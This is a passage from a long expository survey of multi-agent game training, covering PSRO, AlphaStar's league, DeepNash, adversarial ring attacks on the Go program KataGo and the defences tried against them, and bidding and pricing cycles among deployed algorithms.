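2. Have the stored policies play each other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Solve the table, usually by finding a Nash equilibrium. The solution gives each player a probability for each stored policy.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, drawing the opponent for each game with the probabilities from step 3.
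5. Add the new policies to the stock and go back to step 2. Stop when training finds nothing that beats the mixture.

The mixture of opponents stays fixed during step 4, so the learner faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. In rock-paper-scissors, a run that starts with rock adds paper. The equilibrium of the game with only those two moves is to play paper, so the run adds scissors next. Self-play would keep cycling through the same three moves, but PSRO keeps all three, finds that an equal mixture of them is unbeatable, and stops.

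Other choices in step 3 produce other learning rules. Equal weight on all stored policies gives fictitious play, while full weight on the newest one makes each new policy a reply to the one before it.

In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the procedure must end at an equilibrium if every best response is exact, because each round either adds a strategy or shows that no addition would help. But the run may have to add every strategy in the game first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) attributes this problem to equilibria that mix many pure strategies, and tries to shorten the process by adding policies that already randomise.

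Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that nothing guarantees their quality. A run can therefore stop because training failed to find a weakness that still exists.

### Setbacks and costs along the way

Exploitability can rise before it falls. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. The paper's figures follow if the second strategy beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw.

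| Strategies in stock | Mixture chosen | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| First | Always the first | 1 |
| First and second, ordinary method | Always the second | 2 |
| First and second, "anytime" method | First 2/3, second 1/3 | 0.67 |
| All three | Always the third | 0 |

The ordinary method picks the second strategy because it beats everything in stock, and the payoff table contains no sign of the third. The "anytime" method chooses the mixture that does best against an opponent free to use any strategy in the game, so exploitability never rises. (McAleer and colleagues add the two players' figures together, so theirs are twice as large.)

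In this game the setback lasts one round. Setbacks matter more in large games, where designers usually stop long before the procedure has finished and may stop during one. The exact anytime method takes too much computation in large games, so McAleer and colleagues train one opponent continuously while the mixture adjusts to it. This loses the guarantee that exploitability won't rise, though it tended not to rise in their experiments.

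Each round also takes more computation. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, the payoff table has $K^n$ entries, and each entry takes many games to estimate. Two players with 50 policies each need 2,500 entries, and one more policy on each side adds another 101. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the main use of computing time and proposes doing without them. Training also takes a lot of computation, because a new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues addressed this by training a fixed number of policies in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the others, which lost some accuracy. Researchers are still working on both problems. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to use less training data, and *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) aims to converge faster.

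A language model can also take over the training step, as it did for the rock-paper-scissors programs of Hennes and colleagues.

### Training on strengths or on weaknesses

A set of policies can contain an equilibrium and still exploit weak opponents poorly. In the disc game, three evenly spaced agents near the centre can be combined into an unbeatable mixture, so PSRO stops there, although three agents at the edge would win far more from a predictable opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed a variant of PSRO that trains each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against the policies it already beats or draws with. This is meant to build on each policy's strengths and ignore its weaknesses.

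They tested it on a small Colonel Blotto game with ten coins and three areas, and on a related game in which agents compete for customers by choosing locations. Each method could train the same number of new policies. The variant produced the strongest populations in both games, and self-play did worst. But self-play was represented only by its final agent. When the researchers counted all its past versions as a population, it slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO in Blotto, though it still came last in the other game. Much of self-play's apparent weakness in Blotto therefore came from discarding old agents rather than from choosing the wrong training opponents.

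Training that ignores weaknesses can also fail. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the others by 0.4. A run that starts with rock soon has rock, paper and scissors in its population. The variant then trains rock against only rock and scissors. Rock scores 0.5 on average against these two and the fourth move scores 0.4, so the learner keeps playing rock. Paper and scissors stay unchanged for the same reason, and the run ends without trying the best move in the game. Ordinary PSRO would find it, because the fourth move scores 0.4 against the full mixture and the others score 0.

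### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players build up an economy and an army in real time with incomplete information about each other. Perez Nieves and colleagues put the number of possible actions per step at $10^{26}$. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned from records of human games and then trained in a league of agents that kept adapting to each other. The league had three types of agent for each of the game's three races, or playable factions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describe how the three types differed.

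| Agent | Trains against | When a copy joins the pool of past players | Whether it starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and the whole league | At intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current and past main agents | After winning often enough, or after a set number of steps | Each time a copy joins |
| League exploiter | The whole pool | After winning often enough | Sometimes |

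The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to keep. A main exploiter could be a poor player overall, as long as it found a strategy that beat the main agent. Once it succeeded, a copy went into the pool, where the main agent would keep playing against it. The exploiter then started again and looked for another weakness. League exploiters did the same for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

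The league therefore made exploitation and counter-exploitation a deliberate part of training. It also kept stored copies of past exploiters in the pool, which made the main agent less likely to return to a strategy they had already beaten.

AlphaStar chose past opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play, which uses the agent's win rate against each opponent to favour the ones it has trouble beating. Suppose each opponent were weighted by the share of games the agent loses to it. An agent that won 90%, 50% and 10% of its games against three past players would play 7%, 33% and 60% of its training games against them. With equal probabilities, it would play a third of its games against the first player, from whom it had little left to learn.

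*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) contrasts AlphaStar's league training with policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A PSRO learner trains against the policies that the equilibrium uses, while AlphaStar's main agent has to beat every agent in the league. PSRO produces a mixture of policies, whereas the league produces a single network for each race.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. DeepMind (2019) reports that the league ran automatically and did not reuse agents from earlier experiments.

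An agent can rank high among human players and still be exploitable. Li and colleagues trained JiangJun, a xiangqi program, with PSRO and tree search on up to 90 graphics processors. It won 99.41% of its games against people on a phone app, but an opponent trained to exploit it could still beat it occasionally. Most of AlphaStar's human opponents could not study one fixed agent for thousands of games, as a trained exploiter could.

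The evidence on how much the exploiters contributed varies in quality. Perez Nieves and colleagues report that AlphaStar's developers found overcoming weaknesses more important than building on strengths, which favours exploiters over the Balduzzi variant. In one match, AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in its defensive wall. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind credited this to ordinary reinforcement learning and "especially" the exploiters, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*. This is a developer's explanation of one behaviour, but it is plausible because an exploiter would quickly learn to walk through any gap.

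*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the league outside DeepMind. Selecting past opponents by win rate was enough for the training agent to keep surpassing its earlier versions. The exploiters were harder to reproduce. A training period as long as DeepMind's took more than ten days, which left the league with too few members. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent and fell further behind as training went on.

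Exploiters needed more and more training to trouble the main agent, while old opponents kept losing to it. This looks like escalation, but the same pattern would appear if the main agent were converging on a strategy with few weaknesses left. To tell these apart, one would have to give a late exploiter much more training and see whether it still failed.

### DeepNash and the moving reference

Stratego resembles chess with hidden pieces. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths in one of about $10^{66}$ possible ways, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it meets one of theirs. A policy network that learns by self-play in such a game tends to circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it, as the recurrence theorem for simpler games would suggest.

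Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the circling by changing what the agent learns from. Their program, DeepNash, has a reference policy and pays a penalty for moving away from it. Suppose a player makes a move that it currently chooses with probability $p$ and that its reference policy would choose with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$. Let $q$ and $q_{\text{ref}}$ be the same two probabilities for the opponent's move. If the game itself pays the player $r$, the transformed reward is

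$$\tilde{r} = r - \eta\left(\ln\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}} - \ln\frac{q}{q_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\eta = 0.2$, a player that shows heads 80% of the time when its reference is 50% loses 0.094 points for every heads and gains 0.183 for every tails. The opponent's payoff changes by the opposite amounts, so the game stays zero-sum. The more a player favours one move, the less reward it gets for that move, which damps the swings.

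The algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps:

1. Transform the rewards using the current reference policies.
2. Let both players learn the transformed game under the replicator dynamic until they settle.
3. Make the policies they have settled on the new references.

Perolat and colleagues prove that in simple one-move games, the distance to the settling point in step 2 shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t}$. The penalty keeps that point away from the true equilibrium, so the reference has to move. A larger $\eta$ makes each round settle faster but keeps the result closer to the old reference, so more rounds may be needed.

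The paper's example is matching pennies, starting from reference strategies that show heads almost every time. The first settling point in the table comes from the paper, and the last two rows come from solving the same equations twice more.

| Stage | Heads, player who wants to match | Heads, player who wants to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting references | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| First settling point | 90% | 26% |
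| Second settling point | 47% | 39% |
| Third settling point | 48% | 50% |

After three rounds, both players' current policies are close to the equilibrium of 50%. Many other methods rely instead on an average over past play, which would be awkward to extract from a large neural network.

For Stratego, DeepNash approximates each step. A neural network represents the policy, and the reference changes after a fixed number of learning steps whether or not play has fully settled. DeepNash doesn't search ahead during play, but extra rules remove very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes.

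DeepNash played 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website over two weeks in April 2022 and won 42, which put it third in both the yearly and all-time rankings. With so few games, its long-run win rate against such opponents could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against.

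Perolat and colleagues say that training converges to an approximate equilibrium in Stratego. The playing results are consistent with that but can't confirm it, because calculating the best response is infeasible in a game this large. Human opponents also had only two weeks to look for a counter-strategy. DeepNash learned its policy by self-play alone, but during development Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and a co-author of the paper, looked for weaknesses to exploit in successive versions, and his findings led to improvements.

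### New tests of simpler methods

Many researchers came to believe that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in games with hidden information, and compared their own methods with badly tuned versions of it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful comparison in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They chose five games large enough to be hard but small enough that exact exploitability takes under two minutes to calculate. One was a bluffing game with dice, and the other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

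The researchers tested seven algorithms with 50 settings each. They then took the five best settings for each algorithm and game and trained those again from ten new random starts. The study included about 7,000 runs and used more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

The best results came from three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of moves that have worked well. The three performed about equally, and one of them was PPO, a standard method from 2017. R-NaD and a method based on fictitious play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive. Its only notable successes were in one version of Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. The first player can always win that game with a single policy, so PSRO did not need to assemble a mixture for that player.

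These results don't count against regularisation, because the successful methods use it too. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses each new policy by the rule

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,q(A) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the expected value of the moves. KL measures how far one policy is from another, so the second term penalises distance from a reference $\rho$ and the third penalises large changes from the current policy. PPO has counterparts to all three terms. It limits the size of each update and adds a bonus for randomness that works much like a uniform reference. The researchers started all three methods with a larger bonus than is usual in single-player problems. Earlier failures of PPO may therefore have come partly from too small a bonus, and DeepNash's moving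 reference may be unnecessary in games of this size.

Rudolph and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because four of the five games are similar and they tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of successors. Every run also ended after ten million steps, which disadvantages PSRO because it has to divide its steps among many separate best responses. Preliminary runs suggested that all seven algorithms were still becoming less exploitable at that point, so the ranking could change with longer training.

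The comparison is still more informative about cycling than a tournament would be, because it measured exploitability exactly, which nobody can do in StarCraft II or Stratego. Simple self-play with enough regularisation reached low exploitability without a league or a stock of past opponents.

### One designer or several owners

AlphaStar's league and DeepNash both depend on one developer controlling both players. When one of AlphaStar's exploiters succeeded, DeepMind gave the main agent a copy to practise against and reset the exploiter to its initial state. A company that had found a way to beat a rival's program would have no reason to do either. DeepNash's transformed reward requires both players to accept the penalties, and the convergence proof doesn't cover an opponent that ignores them.

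Independent owners also can't choose whom their agents meet. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues showed that agents that learn side by side, each treating the others as part of the environment, can adapt too closely to those opponents and do badly against new ones. The problem got worse when the agents could see less of their surroundings. When a designer keeps a stock of policies, every new agent plays all the old ones, so this overfitting is easier to notice.

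The owners' aims may differ too. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's guarantees with Nash equilibria hold only in two-player zero-sum games. Other games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and separate owners may train towards different ones.

As training costs rise, a designer who pays for both the exploiters and the main agent gets a stronger program for the money and can stop at any time. When two owners compete in a zero-sum contest, each pays for improvements that cancel out the other's, and the owner that stops first risks falling behind. Either owner can run a private league to find its program's weaknesses, but that league will not include the rival's exploiter.

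## Attack-and-defence experiments with Go programs

DeepMind owned both AlphaStar's main agents and the exploiters that attacked them, but in a series of experiments with the board game Go, outside researchers supplied the exploiters. They attacked KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play and is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by changing how it trained, and the researchers then attacked the new versions.

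### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches ahead before it plays. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

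In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves because it is meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first plays early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and to opponents that search more.

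The first attacker took only 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day of computation on a V100 graphics processor). It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the protected version for 2,223 GPU-days, and it used a different method.

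This attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, searching 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

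Human amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, so the three form a strategy cycle. The attacker wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo that amateurs don't share, not by playing Go better in general.

According to the spinning-top hypothesis, cycles should become rarer as players get stronger, and Wang and colleagues describe this cycle as surprising. In a payoff table with only these three players, the equilibrium uses all of them, so Nash clustering would put an amateur, a trick player and a superhuman program in the same top cluster. A fourth program that beat all three would have the top cluster to itself. The hypothesis could therefore still hold for the best possible Go strategies, but KataGo's results against ordinary opponents don't show that it is one of them.

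### Training from seeded positions

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the newest network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*.

But the researchers could retrain the attacker too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, revised 2025). The table gives the best results of ring attackers trained against successive KataGo networks.

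| KataGo network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no seeded positions | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |

The attackers had different amounts and methods of training, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean KataGo was getting easier to beat. These attackers did worse than the original attacker had against an undefended network, so the seeded positions probably helped somewhat.

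Wu added positions from the latest attacks to the training data between the last two networks. The attacker that had won 65% of its games then won only 3%. But the researchers retrained an older attacker for 293 GPU-days, and it won the 75% of games shown in the last row. This attacker builds bigger, oblong rings. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, copied the method by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

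One attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which the December 2023 network needlessly gave away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions made the recapture illegal, and one of the attacker's otherwise doomed groups survived. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply when KataGo searched more. After the developer added positions from these games to the training data, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

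### Changing the network design

*Go has been un-solved* gave an early explanation of the ring weakness, attributing it to convolutional networks combined with a shortage of relevant training data. A convolutional network, the type KataGo used, builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. It may learn a simple way to pass information about a group's empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. This method works in nearly every ordinary position but can fail on a ring, and rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn a better one.

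To test the role of network design, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, the program played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against them. The original attacker, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits.

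The program could misjudge rings even on a small board. In one 11 × 11 position that Black was winning, it gave White an average winning chance of 80% with 512 visits of search. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%. A convolutional network trained in a similar way was also highly vulnerable to the retrained attacker, so the attack didn't depend on the transformer. The researchers consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

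Combining the two designs worked better, though in an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two small networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and the other with transformer layers as well. Each network played the original ring attacker 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attacker succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

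Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, so their experiment measures resistance to a known attack. In the vision-transformer experiment, retraining the attacker turned an almost harmless attack into a very effective one, and the same could happen with the mixed network.

KataGo's training site announced a new, larger network in April 2026. *Transformers are here*, from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has also adopted a transformer design that misreads complicated fights less often. This is an improvement in ordinary play, but earlier networks played ordinary games well and still had the ring weakness. Nobody appears to have published a test of either network against a newly trained attacker.

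### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The third defence was iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training a defender and an attacker. Tseng and colleagues began with the June 2022 KataGo network and its original attacker. In each round, they first trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving. The defender played 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it, usually giving the defender little search at first and more as the attacker improved.

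| Round | Defence training (GPU-days) | Attack training (GPU-days) | Most search the attacker faced in training (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The ninth defender still lost 59% of its games against the ninth attacker at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained two attackers that had never played the defenders from earlier rounds. Both used rings, as the ninth attacker did, and they won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

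The gap between the ninth attacker and the other two makes it hard to interpret a failed attack. Someone who had tried only the other two might have concluded that the ninth defender was nearly safe at 4,096 visits. The results depended on where training started and how it proceeded. The original attacker had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

### New versions against old ones

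The researchers played every attacker against every defender, which makes it possible to distinguish escalation from cycling. With at least 16 visits, each defender typically beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. Attackers generally beat the defenders from earlier rounds, and the ninth attacker could beat every defender even at 4,096 visits. No abandoned attack became effective again, which points to escalation.

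The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against contemporary defenders at 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues think these attackers got stuck in training, since the ninth attacker later beat the same defenders. With very little search, the defenders never became reliable, even against attacks they had trained against.

The defenders' training data partly explains why they didn't forget. It included games from all earlier rounds, much as the Core War programs with a long history kept facing old champions. For the attackers, each round's games replaced those from the round before, but they still beat old defenders without continuing to practise against them.

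The amount of compute used for the attacks is consistent with escalation. In the first round, the attacker needed 238 GPU-days to progress to a defender using 1,024 visits. In the ninth, it reached only 512 visits with 1,005 GPU-days. The comparison is rough, since the researchers changed their settings and stopping rules along the way and estimate that a poor training schedule wasted 420 GPU-days in round four. The compute used for defence did not rise steadily. Nine rounds are too few to tell whether attacks would have kept needing more compute or the defender would eventually have run out of weaknesses.

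This escalation was narrow, because every attacker used a ring. The attackers differed in the ring's size and position and in the shape of the group inside it. A human player can counter all of them the same way, by capturing the inside group before the attacker captures the ring. The defenders learned to resist one variation after another without learning this general defence.

The first and last versions also form a strategy cycle with the original attacker, even though play didn't rotate through it. The June 2022 network beats the ninth defender in 66% of ordinary games when both use 4,096 visits, because defensive training slightly weakened the defender's general play. The ninth defender beats the original attacker, which beats the June 2022 network. If attackers disappeared, an owner would win more games by going back to the June 2022 network, but the original attack would then work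 again.

### What attack and defence cost

The ninth attacker used 26% as much computing as the ninth defender, and the two independent attackers used 5% and 9%. Over the nine rounds, however, attack training took 18 times as much computing as defence training. Both comparisons are correct because most of the computing in the defender's total went to things other than defence training.

| Part of the ninth defender's total | GPU-days | Share |
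|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play up to June 2022 | 21,681 | 76.6% |
| Original attacker | 2,223 | 7.9% |
| Attackers from rounds 1 to 8 | 4,109 | 14.5% |
| Defence training in rounds 1 to 9 | 282 | 1.0% |

Over three-quarters of the defender's total compute went into making KataGo good at Go. Most of the rest went into training attackers, which Tseng and colleagues count towards the defender's total because the defender needed them to practise against. The whole line of attackers, from the original to the ninth, used 26% as much compute as that total. The ninth round of attack training alone used less than 4% as much.

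A low percentage can thus reflect a target that took a lot of compute to train. The vision transformer took 563 GPU-days to train, and its attacker had used more than four times as much, counting the training it inherited. Retraining that attacker took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's training compute. Wang and colleagues put the original attacker at 14% of KataGo's training compute, while the later paper puts it at 10%, mainly because it estimates a higher total for KataGo.

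On average, the defender needed 31 GPU-days to learn to beat a known attacker, and the attacker needed 568 to adapt. Defending against a fixed opponent therefore takes relatively little compute. Against an adaptive opponent, the defender has to find attacks before the opponent does, so it needs compute for attack training as well. Because the opponent needs only one working attack, the defender also has to defend against every attack that might work.

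Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, but this depends on the attacker moving last. In their experiments, the defender can't change once the final attack begins, so the attacker needs to succeed only once. The balance would be different for an owner who could retrain after each defeat, because in every round the defence took far fewer resources than the attack that followed. Even then, the program would keep losing until the owner noticed the attack and finished retraining.

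The researchers suggest making attacks easier to find, so that a defender could practise against many more of them, or updating the defender during an attack. They also propose population training, which might discover rings without outside help.

### Frozen victims and query access

An attacker in these experiments could run the target's network on any position but couldn't see the network's internal numbers. It could also play as many training games as its computing budget allowed. This much access is realistic for an open-source program, but not for a private one that limits its opponents to a few games.

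Attacks sometimes work without this access. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help during play. Access therefore matters most for finding an attack, which people can then use without it.

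All these experiments also concern one game, Go, in which both players see the whole board, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and there is a clear winner. Tseng and colleagues chose it partly because they expected these features to make defence easier. Their results are evidence that a superhuman program can remain exploitable even under conditions that favour defence, but their measurements may not carry over to contests with hidden information or payoffs that aren't zero-sum.

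## Records of deployed bidding and pricing algorithms

The researchers who attacked KataGo could run it themselves, but advertisers and shops see only the bids or prices that their competitors' software produces. They adjust their own in response, often many times a day. These contests also aren't zero-sum between the participants, because when two sellers stop undercutting each other, both earn more and their customers pay higher prices. Economists have studied such contests mainly through records of bids and prices, which can cover thousands of products over a year or more but rarely include the algorithms.

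### Search advertising when bidders paid their own bid

Search engines auction the advertising slots next to their results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the highest bidder gets the top slot. In 2002 Overture, which Yahoo! later bought, generally charged advertisers what they had bid and let them change their bids at any time.

Suppose the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower slot gets 100. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at $10, $4 and $2. C never bids more than $2, so A and B can each secure a slot by bidding $2.01. If B bids that amount, A takes the top slot with $2.02, B replies with $2.03, and so on. The table shows B's options as the bids rise.

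| B's choice | Clicks an hour | B's profit an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lower slot at $2.01 | 100 | $199 |
| Top slot at $2.03 | 200 | $394 |
| Top slot at $2.99 | 200 | $202 |
| Top slot at $3.01 | 200 | $198 |

B keeps outbidding A up to $2.99. Once A bids $3.00, B does better by dropping to $2.01. A then lowers its bid to $2.02, which is enough to keep the top slot. At that price, B wants the top slot again, and the bids start to rise. At any pair of bids, at least one bidder would do better by changing its bid.

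If A and B respond equally fast, each has the top slot half the time. This is inefficient, because the two slots together are worth $2,400 an hour to the advertisers when A is on top but only $1,800 when B is. The search engine collects about $750 an hour on average.

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied bids from June 2002 to June 2003 in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets. In most markets and most periods, bids followed a sawtooth pattern of gradual rises and sudden drops. For one keyword, the pattern continued for at least a week with only occasional deviations.

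Software made the pattern more pronounced. An advertiser could enter the most it would pay for a click into Overture's "autobidder". The program then raised the bid a cent at a time to get the best available position, and lowered it whenever it could do so without losing rank. An advertiser could still gain by entering a false maximum. If B had entered its true value of $4, the program would have kept raising the bid past $3.00, above which B was better off in the lower slot.

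Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what cycling cost Overture by comparing its revenue with what it would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser for the clicks its presence takes from the others. In the example, A's presence takes 100 clicks worth $400 from B and 100 clicks worth $200 from C, so A pays $600 an hour. B pays $200 for displacing C, and total revenue is $800. Under these rules, no bidder can gain in a single auction by misstating its value.

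Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value for that week. They didn't know how many clicks or how much revenue each keyword brought in, so they combined the results using assumptions. For keywords with at least ten bidders on average, the alternative auction would have raised revenue by about 7% if all keywords brought in equal revenue, or 9% if all had the same number of searches and the same average click-through rate. Across all keywords, it would have lowered revenue by about a third on average. Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the popular keywords more relevant because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing. They call their estimates lower bounds, since an advertiser's true value may be higher than anything it bid. But the estimates assume that advertisers would have bid truthfully every week, which the theory guarantees only for a single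 auction.

In the worked example, bids climb to $3.00 and the search engine loses about $50 an hour compared with the alternative auction. If B's autobidder had climbed to $4.00, average revenue would have been about $900, and the search engine would have gained from the cycling.

### After the payment rule changed

Google and later Yahoo! adopted a rule under which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid instead of its own. If everyone in the example bids their full value, A pays $4 a click and B pays $2. A earns $1,200 an hour and would earn $800 in the lower slot. B stays in the lower slot because the top one would cost it $10 a click. Trimming a bid by a few cents no longer saves the bidder anything, which removes the reason for the drops in the sawtooth.

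Advertisers still had reasons to bid strategically under the new rule. If the lower slot brought 180 clicks instead of 100, A would earn $1,440 there and would do better by bidding less than B. An advertiser can also raise its rival's costs. B could bid $9.99 and still pay only $2 a click for the lower slot, while A's price would rise from $4 to $9.99. Advertisers call this jamming. It is risky because if A then cut its bid to $9.98, B would get the top slot and pay $9.98 for clicks worth $4. Gabbard, Kulesza and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search*, found significantly more jamming in real auctions than in models where bids are drawn independently at random.

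Edelman and Ostrovsky looked for signs of continued cycling by recording the top advertiser for ten keywords on both search engines about every seven minutes, from 23 March to 4 April 2005. The median advertiser kept the top slot for only 14 minutes at a time. In one three-hour stretch on Yahoo!, two websites competing for the keyword "mesothelioma" replaced each other 14 times. The researchers argue that the value of a click could hardly change that often.

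The median exaggerates the instability, though, because a brief interruption counts as much as a long stay in the top slot. The median for "arthritis" on Google was also 14 minutes, but in the sequence Edelman and Ostrovsky print, one site held the top slot for 98% of nearly 46 hours. A second site displaced it seven times but had lost the slot by the next observation each time. They suggest that the first advertiser was using fast software and the second was slower or changed its bids by hand. Other keywords were stable, and Travelocity held the top slot for "car rent" on Yahoo! throughout. The researchers did not have the bids for 2005, so they could not rule out technical causes for the changes.

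### Price cycles in theory and simulation

Sellers can produce the same sawtooth upside down, with small price cuts followed by a large increase. In 1988 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analysed two firms that sell identical goods and take turns setting prices. The cheaper firm gets all the customers, so each undercuts the other slightly until the price is close to cost. Both would then like the price to go back up, but the first to raise it loses its customers until the other follows, so each waits for a while, hoping the other will go first. When one sets a high price, the other moves to just below it and the undercutting resumes. Economists call these Edgeworth cycles, and had observed similar ones in Toronto petrol prices before most of the research on pricing algorithms.

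The same model has equilibria in which the price stays high. There, neither firm cuts its price, because a cut would start a price war, and neither raises it, because the other wouldn't follow. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether a pair of learning algorithms will cycle or settle at a high price.

In a study published in 2021, Timo Klein simulated two sellers that set prices using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. When the sellers had only a few prices to choose from, they could learn to hold a single price above the competitive level. As the number of available prices grew, they more often ended up in price cycles, but the average price was still above the competitive level. The simulated sellers faced unchanging costs and customers and had as long as they needed to learn, conditions that real sellers rarely have.

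### Repricing on Amazon

Amazon lists everyone who sells the same product on one page and chooses a default seller, usually one of the cheapest. According to the online appendix to economist Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*, a seller can lose more than half of its demand for the default position when a rival cuts its price by 1%. Many sellers therefore pay for repricing software, which changes their prices automatically when a competitor's price changes.

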